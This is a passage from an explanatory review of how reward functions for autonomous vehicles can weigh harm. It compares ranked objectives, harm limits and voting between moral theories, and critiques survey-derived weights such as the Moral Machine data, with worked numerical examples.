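| Brake | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.03 |
| Ease off | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Hold speed | −2.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.77 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, holding speed is eliminated because it scores poorly under bad luck. Braking and easing off tie, so the choice between them depends on the lower-priority objectives. With no tolerance, braking would win on a difference of 0.07 alone. During training, the learner also estimates future returns using only actions that pass this filter, so it does not learn to expect progress from actions ruled out for safety.

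The team trained the ranked learner in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, then tested it on three unseen junctions. They mainly compared it with a learner that received a weighted sum of the same rewards. They also compared it with a larger version of that weighted-sum learner, which had as many outputs as the ranked learner, and with a baseline that had one output per objective but averaged them to choose an action. Each cell gives collisions, then successes, as percentages of drives.

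| Learner | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8 / 73.7 | 47.2 / 51.3 | 53.8 / 43.4 |
| Weighted sum, larger version | 27.2 / 70.4 | 45.1 / 53.2 | 48.5 / 49.8 |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 40.3 / 59.4 | 61.7 / 37.4 | 60.4 / 39.1 |
| Ranked | 17.5 / 81.6 | 31.4 / 67.9 | 35.3 / 63.7 |

The improvement came from how the ranked learner compared actions. Scoring the objectives separately was not enough, since the learner that averaged the scores did worse than the plain weighted sum. Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked relative to each other produced similar results, as long as the learner used the ranking during training.

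A variant that applied the ranking only when choosing actions, not during training, had fewer collisions at every density (13.6, 27.7 and 33.5 per cent) but completed fewer drives in the two denser settings. The variant performed better under the ranking, which puts safety first, although the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

The ranked learner's advantage over weighted sums also depends on which weighted sum it is compared with. The agent with an added risk term in *Balancing Progress and Safety* had collision rates close to the ranked learner's at the same three densities, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. Neither experiment tests a ranking of victims, because the ranked learner's top objective covers every collision and every departure from the road.

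### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority works best when paths often tie on the highest-priority rule. In the rulebook examples, every path that avoids a collision scores exactly 0 on the collision rule, so the lower rules determine the choice among those paths. Ties become rare when the score is a probability of injury, so the lower rules seldom affect the choice.

If avoiding human harm always comes first, a car should stay in the garage whenever a trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring somebody and staying parked carries none. The passenger's reason for travelling doesn't matter, because it ranks lower. Traffic rules also rank lower, so the car should drive on the wrong side of the road if that lowers the risk by one in a billion. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes a milder version of this problem, in which a learner gives up substantial progress for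 a negligible gain in clearance and may end up standing still.

Under strict priority for safety, the car would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. The designer can fix this with a tolerance, such as treating risks within two in a million of each other as tied. The car then makes an ordinary trip but stays at home on an icy night, when the risk is five in a million. Setting the tolerance means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the kind of judgement that strict priority seemed to avoid. Differences in the risk of human harm have no weight within the tolerance, so the car may double a small risk to save a second, but it will not accept a larger difference to save any amount of time.

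The tolerance must also apply to the right unit. A car that decides ten times a second makes 9,000 decisions in a 15-minute trip. If each decision could add a risk of two in a million, the risk for the trip could reach 1.8 per cent.

Tolerances can make preferences circular. For example, three routes might take 12, 11 and 10 minutes and carry risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a million. If the tolerance is 1.5 in a million, the 11-minute route beats the 12-minute one because their risks count as tied and it is faster. The 10-minute route beats the 11-minute one for the same reason. But the 12-minute route beats the 10-minute one because its risk is lower by 2 in a million, which exceeds the tolerance. The ranked learner avoids this circle by dropping any action that a surviving action beats on the current objective. Here it drops the 10-minute route and then chooses the 11-minute route, which is the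 faster of the remaining two.

In the densest traffic of the CARLA tests, halving the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced the share of drives with a collision from 51.2 to 35.3 per cent. These tolerances apply to rescaled returns, so a regulator could not infer an acceptable chance of injury from them.

### A limit on expected harm

The second alternative states the acceptable level of harm directly. The designer sets a limit d, and the learner seeks the highest driving reward among policies that respect it:

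$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J is its expected driving return and D is its expected total harm. A common method turns this into a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(D(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ (lambda) is a penalty for each unit of harm. The learner alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ with a step size k:

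$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + k\,(D(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

While harm exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm in the next round. If harm falls below the limit, λ shrinks, possibly to zero.

In an invented case, a car chooses a speed s of up to 10 metres per second. It earns 2s points and causes s²/100 units of expected harm, and the limit is 0.36. For a given λ, the best speed is 100/λ or 10, whichever is lower. With a step size of 10, training goes as follows:

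| Round | λ | Speed (m/s) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 0.39 |
| Final | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.36 |

At the end of training, the car drives exactly as it would under a weighted sum that deducts 16.7 points per unit of harm. The final multiplier is therefore a weight on harm, found by training instead of chosen by hand. It also measures how much driving reward the car would gain from a slightly looser limit. If the designer tightens the limit to 0.09, the car slows to 3 metres per second and the weight doubles to 33.3.

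A limit is more robust than a weight to changes in other parts of the reward. If the points for speed double, a car with a fixed weight of 16.7 accelerates to 10 metres per second, whereas with the limit, λ rises to 33.3 and the speed stays at 6.

The method doesn't reward the car for reducing harm below the limit, so the car will let harm rise to the limit whenever that earns more reward. A limit on average harm can also hide a concentration of risk on one group, such as cyclists, unless that group has its own limit and multiplier. A limit of zero would keep the car from driving at all, because all driving carries some risk.

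If every street has the same harm limit, an equally severe injury counts for less on a more dangerous street. Where the same speed causes twice the harm, a limit of 0.36 holds the car to 4.2 metres per second, and the multiplier settles at 11.8. A single limit covering both streets together would produce one exchange rate.

### The agent built by Li and Okhrin

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin applied a constraint of this kind to recorded traffic. They revised the paper in November 2025 under the title *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The agent chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and conventional control software then steers the car.

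The limit applies to a cost that gives equal weights to the three principles in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues: average risk, gaps in risk and the greatest harm. To estimate the probability of a collision, the software first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap at their expected positions. If they would not, the probability is zero. If they would, it is

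$$P = e^{-D_m^2/2}$$

where D<sub>m</sub> is the distance between the two positions, scaled by the uncertainty of the prediction. This is quick to compute but crude. A pedestrian whom the software expects to pass 20 centimetres from the bumper adds no risk, even if the prediction is very uncertain.

Costs are close to zero in most steps, so a learner that samples its past experience evenly rarely sees the dangerous moments. Li and Okhrin make it replay steps more often when its predictions were badly wrong:

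$$p = \omega_r |\delta_r| + \omega_c |\delta_c|$$

δ<sub>r</sub> and δ<sub>c</sub> are the errors in predicting reward and cost, and the weights ω<sub>r</sub> and ω<sub>c</sub> shift towards whichever error is larger. Suppose the reward error is 0.1 in two steps, and the cost error is 0 in one and 1 in the other. With their formula for the weights, the priorities are 0.08 and 0.85, so the learner can replay the dangerous step about ten times as often.

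They trained on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in six American cities, and tested on 75 others, all in the MetaDrive simulator. The baselines left out the replay method, the agent's memory of recent steps, or the constraint. The table gives average risks, and the agents with a cost limit had it set to 0.6.

| Agent | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No harm cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
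| Harm cost subtracted from the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Constraint, no memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Constraint, no special replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Full agent | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Full agent, limiting only risk to itself | 0.041 | 0.099 |

The full agent imposed less than half as much risk on others as the agent with a fixed penalty. Tightening the limit reduced risk to others from 0.099 at a limit of 1.0 to 0.088 at 0.75 and 0.071 at 0.6. But the spread across results was as large as the averages, and a different fixed penalty might have closed part of the gap. The constraint alone achieved little, and in training with a limit of 1.0, only the full agent kept its costs within the limit.

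Li and Okhrin emphasise protecting pedestrians and cyclists, but they separate the measured risks only into those to the agent's own car and those to everyone else. Their evidence about particular road users comes from selected scenes. In one, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane. The agent with no harm cost overtakes with an uncomfortably small gap, and the versions without memory or special replay make similarly risky attempts. The full agent stays behind the cyclist, and the risk it imposes on others peaks at around 0.1. In another scene, the full agent moves left to give a cyclist room and slows for a vehicle turning into its path, while two of the baselines hit that vehicle. These scenes illustrate the behaviour but cannot establish how much safer cyclists would be on average.

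### One van, three methods

The car from the earlier example can wait behind the parked van, pass it at 5 metres per second or pass it at 10. The risks to a pedestrian who may step out are those calculated earlier for these speeds, and the driving rewards are invented. Bold type marks the chosen option.

| | Wait | Pass at 5 m/s | Pass at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving reward | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Expected human harm | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
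| Weighted sum, 200 points per unit of harm | 0 | 3.82 | **4.60** |
| Strict priority, human harm first | **First** | Second | Third |
| Constraint, harm of at most 0.001 | 0 | **4** | Not allowed |

A designer could make all three methods choose the slow pass, using any weight between about 270 and 4,400 for the weighted sum and a tolerance of 0.001 for strict priority. The methods still respond differently when the scene changes. With a weight of 1,000, the car switches to the fast pass if that pass's driving reward rises from 7 to 16, whereas a car with the limit never switches, however high the reward. If rain raises the risk of the slow pass from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the weighted score drops only from 3.1 to 2.9 and the weighted-sum car still passes slowly, while the car with the limit waits behind the van.

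## Letting moral theories vote on the action

Fixed weights, strict priorities and limits on harm all require the designer to decide which harms matter. Ecoffet and Lehman consider a designer who divides credence between moral theories and wants each theory to influence the agent in proportion to its credence. They let the theories vote on each action in the trolley grid described earlier, where the agent can divert a trolley from X people ahead onto one bystander.

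### Points without a common unit

A credence-weighted sum gives more influence to the theory with the larger numbers. In the classic trolley case with X people ahead, diverting scores −1 under both utilitarianism and deontology, while staying scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. With equal credences, diverting totals −1 and staying totals −X/2, so the agent diverts when X is greater than two.

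Another designer could just as well write the deontological penalty as −10. Diverting then totals −5.5, so the agent diverts only when more than 11 people are ahead. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both figures, and the agents' choices differed markedly.

The theories' scores are hard to compare because a utilitarian point stands for one person harmed, while a deontological point stands for how far the agent caused the harm. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that neither can be converted into the other.

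An unlikely theory can also determine the action if its scores are large enough. Suppose a designer has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory that assigns −1,000 to any swerve into a bystander. The weighted sum then favours diverting only if at least 12 people are ahead. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines this problem mathematically and proposes choosing the action with the highest median score, or the highest average after trimming the extremes. Both remedies reduce the influence of extreme scores, but they still compare numbers from different theories without a common unit.

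### Nash voting

Nash voting gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode, which is one run of the simulation. At each step, a separate program for each theory casts a vote of any size, for or against, on every available action. The agent carries out the action with the highest credence-weighted total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i V_i(s, a)$$

V<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is theory i's vote on action a in state s, and C<sub>i</sub> is the credence in that theory. Voting reduces the program's budget by the sum of the votes' absolute values. If that sum exceeds the remaining budget, the software shrinks the votes to fit, and the program has no votes for the rest of the episode. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried deducting the square of each vote, but training became less stable.

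The programs are trained in competition, each to maximize its total on its own theory's scale. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could raise its total by changing only its own votes. The programs therefore learn to vote tactically. If an episode contains a single decision, leftover votes have no use, so the utilitarian program uses its whole budget to vote for diverting, whether that would save one extra person or nine. The deontological program uses its whole budget to vote for staying, and the theory with the higher credence wins.

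### Variance voting

Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each vote from the theory's own scores. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the total score that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a now and follows the jointly chosen policy afterwards. Let μ<sub>i</sub>(s) be the average of these totals over the k available actions. The theory's typical spread, σ<sub>i</sub>, comes from

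$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbf{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \bigl(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\bigr)^2\right]$$

where E averages over the situations that the agent encounters. Each theory's vote on an action is the gap between that action's score and the average, divided by the spread:

$$V_i(s, a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

The agent carries out the action with the highest credence-weighted total, as under Nash voting. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when a theory gives every action the same score. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the votes stay the same. When Ecoffet and Lehman changed the deontological penalty from −1 to −10, the agent made the same choices.

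They also show that Nash voting becomes variance voting if the programs must vote in line with their theories' preferences. The proof assumes a squared cost and a fixed sequence of situations.

Each theory's expected totals have to account for votes it will lose later. Q-learning, a standard learning method, assumes that each theory will get its preferred action at the next step. In the case of the guard who protects a large man, this assumption made the utilitarian vote favour lying to the guard, because it expected the agent to push the man afterwards. The deontological vote then often blocked the push, so the lie was pointless. A car could make the same kind of mistake by pulling into the opposite lane to overtake when the next vote will reject the manoeuvre. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by training on the next action that the agent actually takes.

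Once the spreads stop changing, an agent using variance voting behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is C<sub>i</sub>/σ<sub>i</sub>. Variance voting therefore produces an exchange rate between theories, much as fixed weights do, but uses a statistical rule to set it.

### The classic trolley case by hand

The following example simplifies the simulation, in which the agent moves over several steps and X need not be a whole number. In the example, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the credences are equal, and each episode contains one decision.

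The utilitarian scores, −1 and −X, each lie (X − 1)/2 from their average, so the variance at a given X is (X − 1)²/4. Averaged over the ten values of X, this is 7.125, and its square root, the utilitarian spread, is 2.67. The deontological scores, −1 and 0, always lie 0.5 from their average, so the deontological spread is 0.5. The agent diverts when the utilitarian vote for diverting exceeds the deontological vote for staying:

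$$\frac{X - 1}{2.67} > \frac{1}{0.5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X > 6.34$$

The agent therefore diverts when seven or more people are ahead. Under this rule, unlike Nash voting, the decision depends on the stakes. With two people ahead, the agent diverts only if the credence in utilitarianism exceeds 84 per cent, whereas 37 per cent is enough with ten ahead.

The doomsday action adds an option that is never the best choice under either theory. Ecoffet and Lehman score it at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Pradhan and colleagues keep the −300 but use −100 for deontology.

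| Options | Utilitarian spread | Deontological spread | Utilitarian points equal to one deontological point | Agent diverts when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert or stay | 2.67 | 0.50 | 5.3 | X is 7 or more |
| With doomsday at −300 and −10 | 139.9 | 4.50 | 31.1 | Never, since X would have to exceed 32.1 |
| With doomsday at −300 and −100 | 139.9 | 46.9 | 3.0 | X is 4 or more |

Doomsday widens both theories' spreads, and the theory whose spread grows by the larger factor loses influence over the remaining choice. Utilitarianism loses influence with −10, and deontology loses it with −100. With −100, the agent diverts for four people, just above the threshold of 3.98.

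Driving has an equivalent of the doomsday button, since a car on a busy street can nearly always steer into a bus queue. No theory would recommend this, but the number of points it loses under each theory would still affect whether the car swerves in an ordinary emergency.

The range of training scenes also affects the agent's choice. If X ran from 1 to 100 instead, the utilitarian spread would be 28.7 without doomsday, and the agent would divert only for 59 people or more. The same scene with seven people would then end differently because the simulator contained larger crowds.

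### Stakes, compromise and doomsday in the simulations

The original experiments show the same patterns. Under Nash voting in the classic case, the theory with the higher credence won whatever the value of X. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley decisions in one episode, with a single voting budget for both and an unknown number of people in the second. The programs learned to save votes when few people were at risk in the first decision, which made the agent partly sensitive to the stakes.

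Another experiment offered a middle course:

| | Push the large man | Divert onto two people | Let the trolley hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting onto two people avoids the worst outcome under deontology and still saves lives when X is above 2. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose this option, because it isn't the best option under either theory. When the programs were trained without knowing which theory they faced, they could no longer tailor their votes to it, and the agent occasionally chose this compromise.

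Variance voting readily selected the middle course when the credences were similar, and did so more often as X, the number of people ahead, rose. The simplified method produces the same pattern. The middle course wins when the credence in utilitarianism is between 58 and 81 per cent with three people ahead, and between 15 and 81 per cent with ten.

Adding a doomsday option to the classic case reversed the strengths of the two methods. Variance voting switched from diverting to staying in many situations, while Nash voting was unaffected. Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the doomsday option would return if a third theory, with a tiny credence, ranked it highly.

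These results come from maps of the agent's choices, each based on a single training run. Where training did not settle, Ecoffet and Lehman picked the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Nash voting was unstable most often, and when they repeated the middle-course problem within an episode, Nash voting never settled. Variance voting was steadier, but they constructed a case in which it cannot settle. There, the policy determines which situations arise, those situations determine the spreads, and the new spreads reverse the policy.

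### Adding harm attributes to the vote

Pradhan and colleagues added justice as a third theory, which penalizes harming humans and lawful people, and ran both voting methods. They give the fullest results for the scene with an animal on the side track and X people crossing lawfully ahead.

Under Nash voting, the attributes steered the agent away from harming humans, but the agent did not distinguish between harming few people and many. It also behaved similarly whether the credence in utilitarianism or the credence in justice was varied. This would be expected from the budget rule, because extra charges can change which action a theory prefers, but in a single decision the program spends its whole budget either way.

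Under variance voting, the agent responded to the number of people through both the utilitarian and justice scores. Under deontology, the agent limited the harm from its own actions as the number of people grew, but disregarded the victims' attributes.

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that variance voting is the better method and suits both single decisions and sequences. Their evidence is a set of shaded charts from a two-dimensional grid. They use no driving benchmark and give no measure of success beyond the patterns in the charts. Their list of harms includes the doomsday action, but they report no result for it. They leave a three-dimensional simulation to future work.

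Responding to the number of people at risk is also a weak test of a method. Suppose the simplified method is applied to the paper's animal scene, with a credence of one third in each theory and the justice penalties counted once per person. The spreads are 2.67 for utilitarianism, 0.5 for deontology and 5.77 for justice. With three people ahead, utilitarianism contributes 0.75 and justice 0.87 in favour of diverting, while deontology contributes 2 in favour of staying. The agent therefore hits three people to spare an animal and diverts only when there are four, whereas a plain credence-weighted sum would divert for two.

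Variance voting does worse here because deontology's scores for the available actions never differ by more than one point. Dividing by that small spread inflates the point until it outweighs several lives. A designer could give deontology a separate, smaller penalty for harming animals, but the inflation would remain in scenes with a human bystander.

The reward equation that Pradhan and colleagues print still has the form of the credence-weighted sum that voting was meant to replace. Variance voting divides each theory's total, including any attribute charges, by that total's own spread, so the totals must be kept separate.

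### What equal say means

Ecoffet and Lehman defend voting with a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. They took dividing by the spread from philosophy. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the fullest defence of this method in *Moral Uncertainty*, where they ask what it takes for equally credible theories to have equal say.

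An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort everything into permitted and forbidden. In their example, a woman could lie to a murderer to save her family. She is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If the gaps are equal across all possible decisions, lying is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she must tell the truth.

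They give two arguments for using the spread instead. First, a theory that scores every option the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being all the same. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation (the spread), so equal influence requires equal spreads. Second, they measure influence by how much the decision improves, on a theory's own scale, when credence in that theory rises slightly. Making that improvement equal for all theories also requires equal spreads.

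Equal say can also be defined in other ways. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* derives rival rules, including Lockhart's, from different starting assumptions, and prefers variance only tentatively. Leicht (2023) proposes that each theory distribute the same fixed sum of points across the options. The designer's choice among these rules affects who gets hit.

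Designers must also decide which situations to include when they measure the spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* warns that measuring it separately for each decision can produce circular advice, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the classic trolley case, the utilitarian vote would also stop depending on how many people are at risk. The utilitarian gap of X − 1, divided by the spread of (X − 1)/2, is 2 for any X above 1, the same as the deontological vote. Measuring across many situations avoids this, but the result then depends on the largest crowd in the simulator.

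### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a good voting rule should meet. Applied to moral theories, three of them are:

- Non-dictatorship: the outcome does not simply follow one theory chosen in advance.
- Pareto: if every theory prefers action A to action B, the agent does not choose B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agent chooses A over B, adding another action does not make it choose B.

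Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no deterministic rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings. Adding scores on a common scale avoids this result, but it requires a comparison between theories that is missing here.

Variance voting meets the Pareto condition once training has settled, because if every theory scores one action above another, that action's total must also be higher. It fails independence, as the doomsday case shows. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets independence but fails the Pareto condition, though they have no proof.

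Choosing a theory at random would not solve the problem for a car. For each decision, the agent could pick one theory with probability equal to its credence and take the action that theory scores highest. It would then never choose a compromise that two theories both score at 99 out of 100 if each scores a different action at 100. At ten decisions a second, a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent would also determine the car's action about once every 100 seconds.

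Independence also fails, less obviously, when a designer splits one option into several. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats minus how many beat it. In their trolley example, flipping the switch wins by 50 to 40 over doing nothing. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50. Variance voting has the same weakness, and a designer could split a swerve in many ways if the car can steer at any of a hundred angles.

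Their remedy is to give each option a size, so that two versions of a swerve share the size of one. This solves the problem of duplicate options but not the problem of the doomsday option. In the trolley illustration, even if the doomsday option, scored at −300 and −10, has a size of only 1 per cent, the agent diverts the trolley only when more than 28.8 people are ahead.

Szabo and Modgil (2025) question the Pareto condition in *Accounting for Context*. They argue that credence in a theory should depend on the situation, and even on the action. For instance, a robot with little time to calculate should rely less on utilitarianism for an action whose consequences it cannot predict.

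Suppose utilitarianism scores pulling onto a verge at −1 and braking in lane at −2, while deontology scores them at −4 and −5. Both theories rank the verge higher. With equal credences, the verge scores −2.5 and braking scores −3.5, so the car pulls onto the verge. If the credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.1 for the verge alone, because the car cannot predict what lies beyond it, the verge scores −3.7 against −3.5 for braking. The car then brakes, even though both theories still rank the verge higher. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a statistical paradox and not necessarily a fault. A designer could avoid the reversal by including the uncertainty in the estimate of harm on the verge and leaving the credences unchanged.

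### Whether a theory should be a voter

Fairness is a reason to count people's votes equally, but it doesn't apply to theories, which can't be wronged. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and defend equal say as a way to stay neutral between theories when there is no fact about how their scores compare. If two theories share a unit, less may be at stake under one of them, and the designer should add their scores directly.

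The same reasoning counts against Nash voting. Human voters can misstate their preferences, so election rules have to guard against tactical voting. But the designer of an agent already has every theory's scores, and MacAskill and colleagues see no sense in which a theory could lie about them. Nash voting introduces tactical voting into a problem that didn't have it, which makes the method insensitive to stakes.

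Scoring a theory in points may also misrepresent it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) reviews the distinction philosophers draw between "good" and "bad", which come in degrees, and "right" and "wrong", which do not. A deontologist who holds that steering into a bystander is wrong is not assigning the act a degree of badness. If the prohibition is converted into a score of −1, saving enough people in the car's path can outweigh it, and many deontologists would not recognise the result as their view.

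Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a trained agent can offer no real justification for what it did beyond having maximised its reward. A vote leaves a somewhat better record. In the classic case with seven people ahead, the log would contain a vote of 2.25 from utilitarianism for diverting and a vote of 2 from deontology for staying. But the 2.25 is six lives divided by 2.67, which depends on how many people the designer placed on the track during training, and the injured bystander could reasonably ask why that number should have affected the decision.

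## Where the weights come from

An injured bystander could ask who chose any weight in a reward function and on what grounds, whether the weight multiplies a harm or a moral theory. Knox and colleagues list many groups with a stake in how a car drives, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves these groups' interests. Each common way of choosing weights takes input from only some of these groups.

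| Source of weights | Whose judgement counts | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|
| Online dilemmas | Volunteers who visit a website | People who would never visit it |
| Stories about ordinary driving | A recruited panel | Everyone outside the panel |
| Comparisons of outcomes | A few raters | Most road users |
| Written trade-offs | Whoever writes them, and any language model that interprets them | Other people in traffic |
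| Money values | Government agencies, and people whose spending shows what they pay for safety | People with little to spend |
| Settings in the car | The passenger | Everyone outside the car |

### What the Moral Machine asked

Visitors to the Moral Machine saw a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and chose the outcome they preferred. The car could stay on course or swerve. The groups differed in number, species, age, gender, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing lawfully, and some scenes set passengers against pedestrians. Thapa and colleagues report that the dataset contains 40 million decisions, in ten languages and from 233 countries.

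Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine experiment in *Nature* in 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The participants were volunteers, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. A huge sample does not correct for this skew. Suppose that 60 per cent of young people and 40 per cent of older people favour some choice. If young people make up 80 per cent of the sample, 56 per cent of answers favour it. If young people make up only 30 per cent of the population, the true figure is 46 per cent, so most people do not favour it. Researchers can reweight the answers, but only by traits they recorded, such as age.

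The format also shaped the answers. Participants had to choose one group over the other, and the survey by Bigman and Gray suggests that some of these preferences nearly disappear when people can choose to treat both sides equally. Every outcome was certain, so the data don't measure how much risk people would accept.

### From choices to credences

Thapa and colleagues set credences from the Moral Machine data using scenes that pit one person against two to five others, or two people against a larger group. They count swerving to save the larger group as the utilitarian choice and staying in lane as the deontological one.

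To turn choices into numbers, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives each option a strength β, and the probability that people choose option i over option j is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of participants spare three people and 20 per cent spare one. The odds are 4 to 1, so the difference in strength is ln 4, or about 1.39. Putting that difference back into the formula gives 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 as the credence in utilitarianism, which leaves 0.2 for deontology.

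With only two options, the model returns the share it was given. It is more useful when comparisons form a chain. If 80 per cent prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C, the differences add up to 2.77, and the model predicts that 94 per cent prefer A to C. Thapa and colleagues don't chain comparisons, because they calculate a separate credence for each scene.

The weak step is treating the choice as evidence that someone holds a particular theory, because people who are not utilitarians may make the same choice. Someone who believes in strict duties may still think that a car bound to hit somebody should hit as few people as possible. Someone who favours rules that everyone could accept in advance may also spare the three, since each of the four people was more likely to be in the larger group. The 80 per cent is also a share of people, whereas a credence is a designer's degree of confidence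 that a theory is right. A designer may decide to defer to the majority, but that is a political choice that needs its own defence.

### Counting the same people twice

Another problem is that calculating a new credence for each number of people counts that number twice in the decision. It affects the credence, because participants saw how many people were at risk before they answered, and it affects the utilitarian score, which loses a point for every death.

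The simplified variance vote for the classic trolley case shows the size of the effect. The shares below are invented. Each ratio divides the credence-weighted vote for swerving by the one for staying, so the agent swerves when the ratio is above 1.

| People ahead | Share who would spare them | Ratio with credence fixed at 0.7 | Ratio with a separate credence for each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
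| 3 | 80% | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 85% | 1.31 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 88% | 1.75 | 5.49 |

With a fixed credence, going from two people to five quadruples the ratio, because three more lives are at stake. With separate credences, the ratio rises more than twelvefold, and the agent starts swerving at three people instead of four. Szabo and Modgil argue that credence may depend on the situation because some theories are harder to apply in some situations, but having more people on the road doesn't make utilitarianism more likely to be true.

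In the simulations by Thapa and colleagues, an agent with survey-based credences and Nash voting always swerved into one person to save two or more. This was close to guaranteed, because in a single decision Nash voting follows the theory with the higher credence, which is the one that matches the majority's choice in the survey. A table of survey majorities would have given the same answers. Under variance voting, the agent swerved in every case except the one with two people ahead, where it went against the majority.

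Thapa and colleagues conclude that human preferences bring the agent's decisions closer to people's. They compared it with agents that had random credences, which are a weak baseline. They also acknowledge that the dataset leaves out degrees of risk, vehicle speed, weather and road quality.

### A patent application on the same method

Rathore and Griffith filed their patent application in November 2025, with Texas State University as the assignee, and the patent office published it in May 2026. The broadest claim covers training an agent on moral judgements collected through a "moral machine framework" and using the agent's preferred action to control a vehicle. Narrower claims add the Bradley-Terry model and the vote. Publication does not mean that a patent has been granted, and the application is not evidence that any car uses the method.

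One claim that goes beyond the earlier paper is that a large language model simulates moral reasoning from the dataset while "considering demographic distinctions in human preferences". This phrase could refer to differences between the people who answered, in which case a car's behaviour might depend on whose answers its maker chose. It could also refer to differences between the people at risk, since the background section mentions decision biases based on age or gender. In that case, German law would forbid the car from using such a preference when it cannot avoid choosing between lives.

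### Judging ordinary driving

*Morality on the road* (2025) replaces fatal dilemmas with short stories about everyday trips. In one, a parent is running late driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up to beat the red light. The child then either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. A second story is about a man driving his mother's cat to an animal hospital. Each story has eight versions, which combine these kinds of details in different ways.

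The researchers recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, mainly in North America. After removing 32 people who gave the same rating throughout, they had 274 participants. Each read one version of each story and rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

Obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 2.73 points on average, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. Good character added about 2.1 points, judging by the published test statistics. But the cat story explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 49 per cent for the school run, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. Conduct and character then mattered about equally:

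| | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Stopping adds 1.8 points for the abusive parent and 3.2 for the caring one. A weighted sum adds the same amount for both, so it cannot reproduce this pattern without an extra term for the combination of parent and action.

The ratings would also make poor weights on harm. If a designer deducted 2.73 points for breaking a rule and 1.08 for a minor crash, two minor crashes would lose the car fewer points than one broken rule. The ratings make more sense as judgments of a driver, whom people may blame for running a light even if nothing happens. A car uses its reward function to compare risks before anyone knows the outcome, whereas these participants knew how each trip ended. They were also judging human drivers, and a car has no obvious equivalent of being a caring parent.

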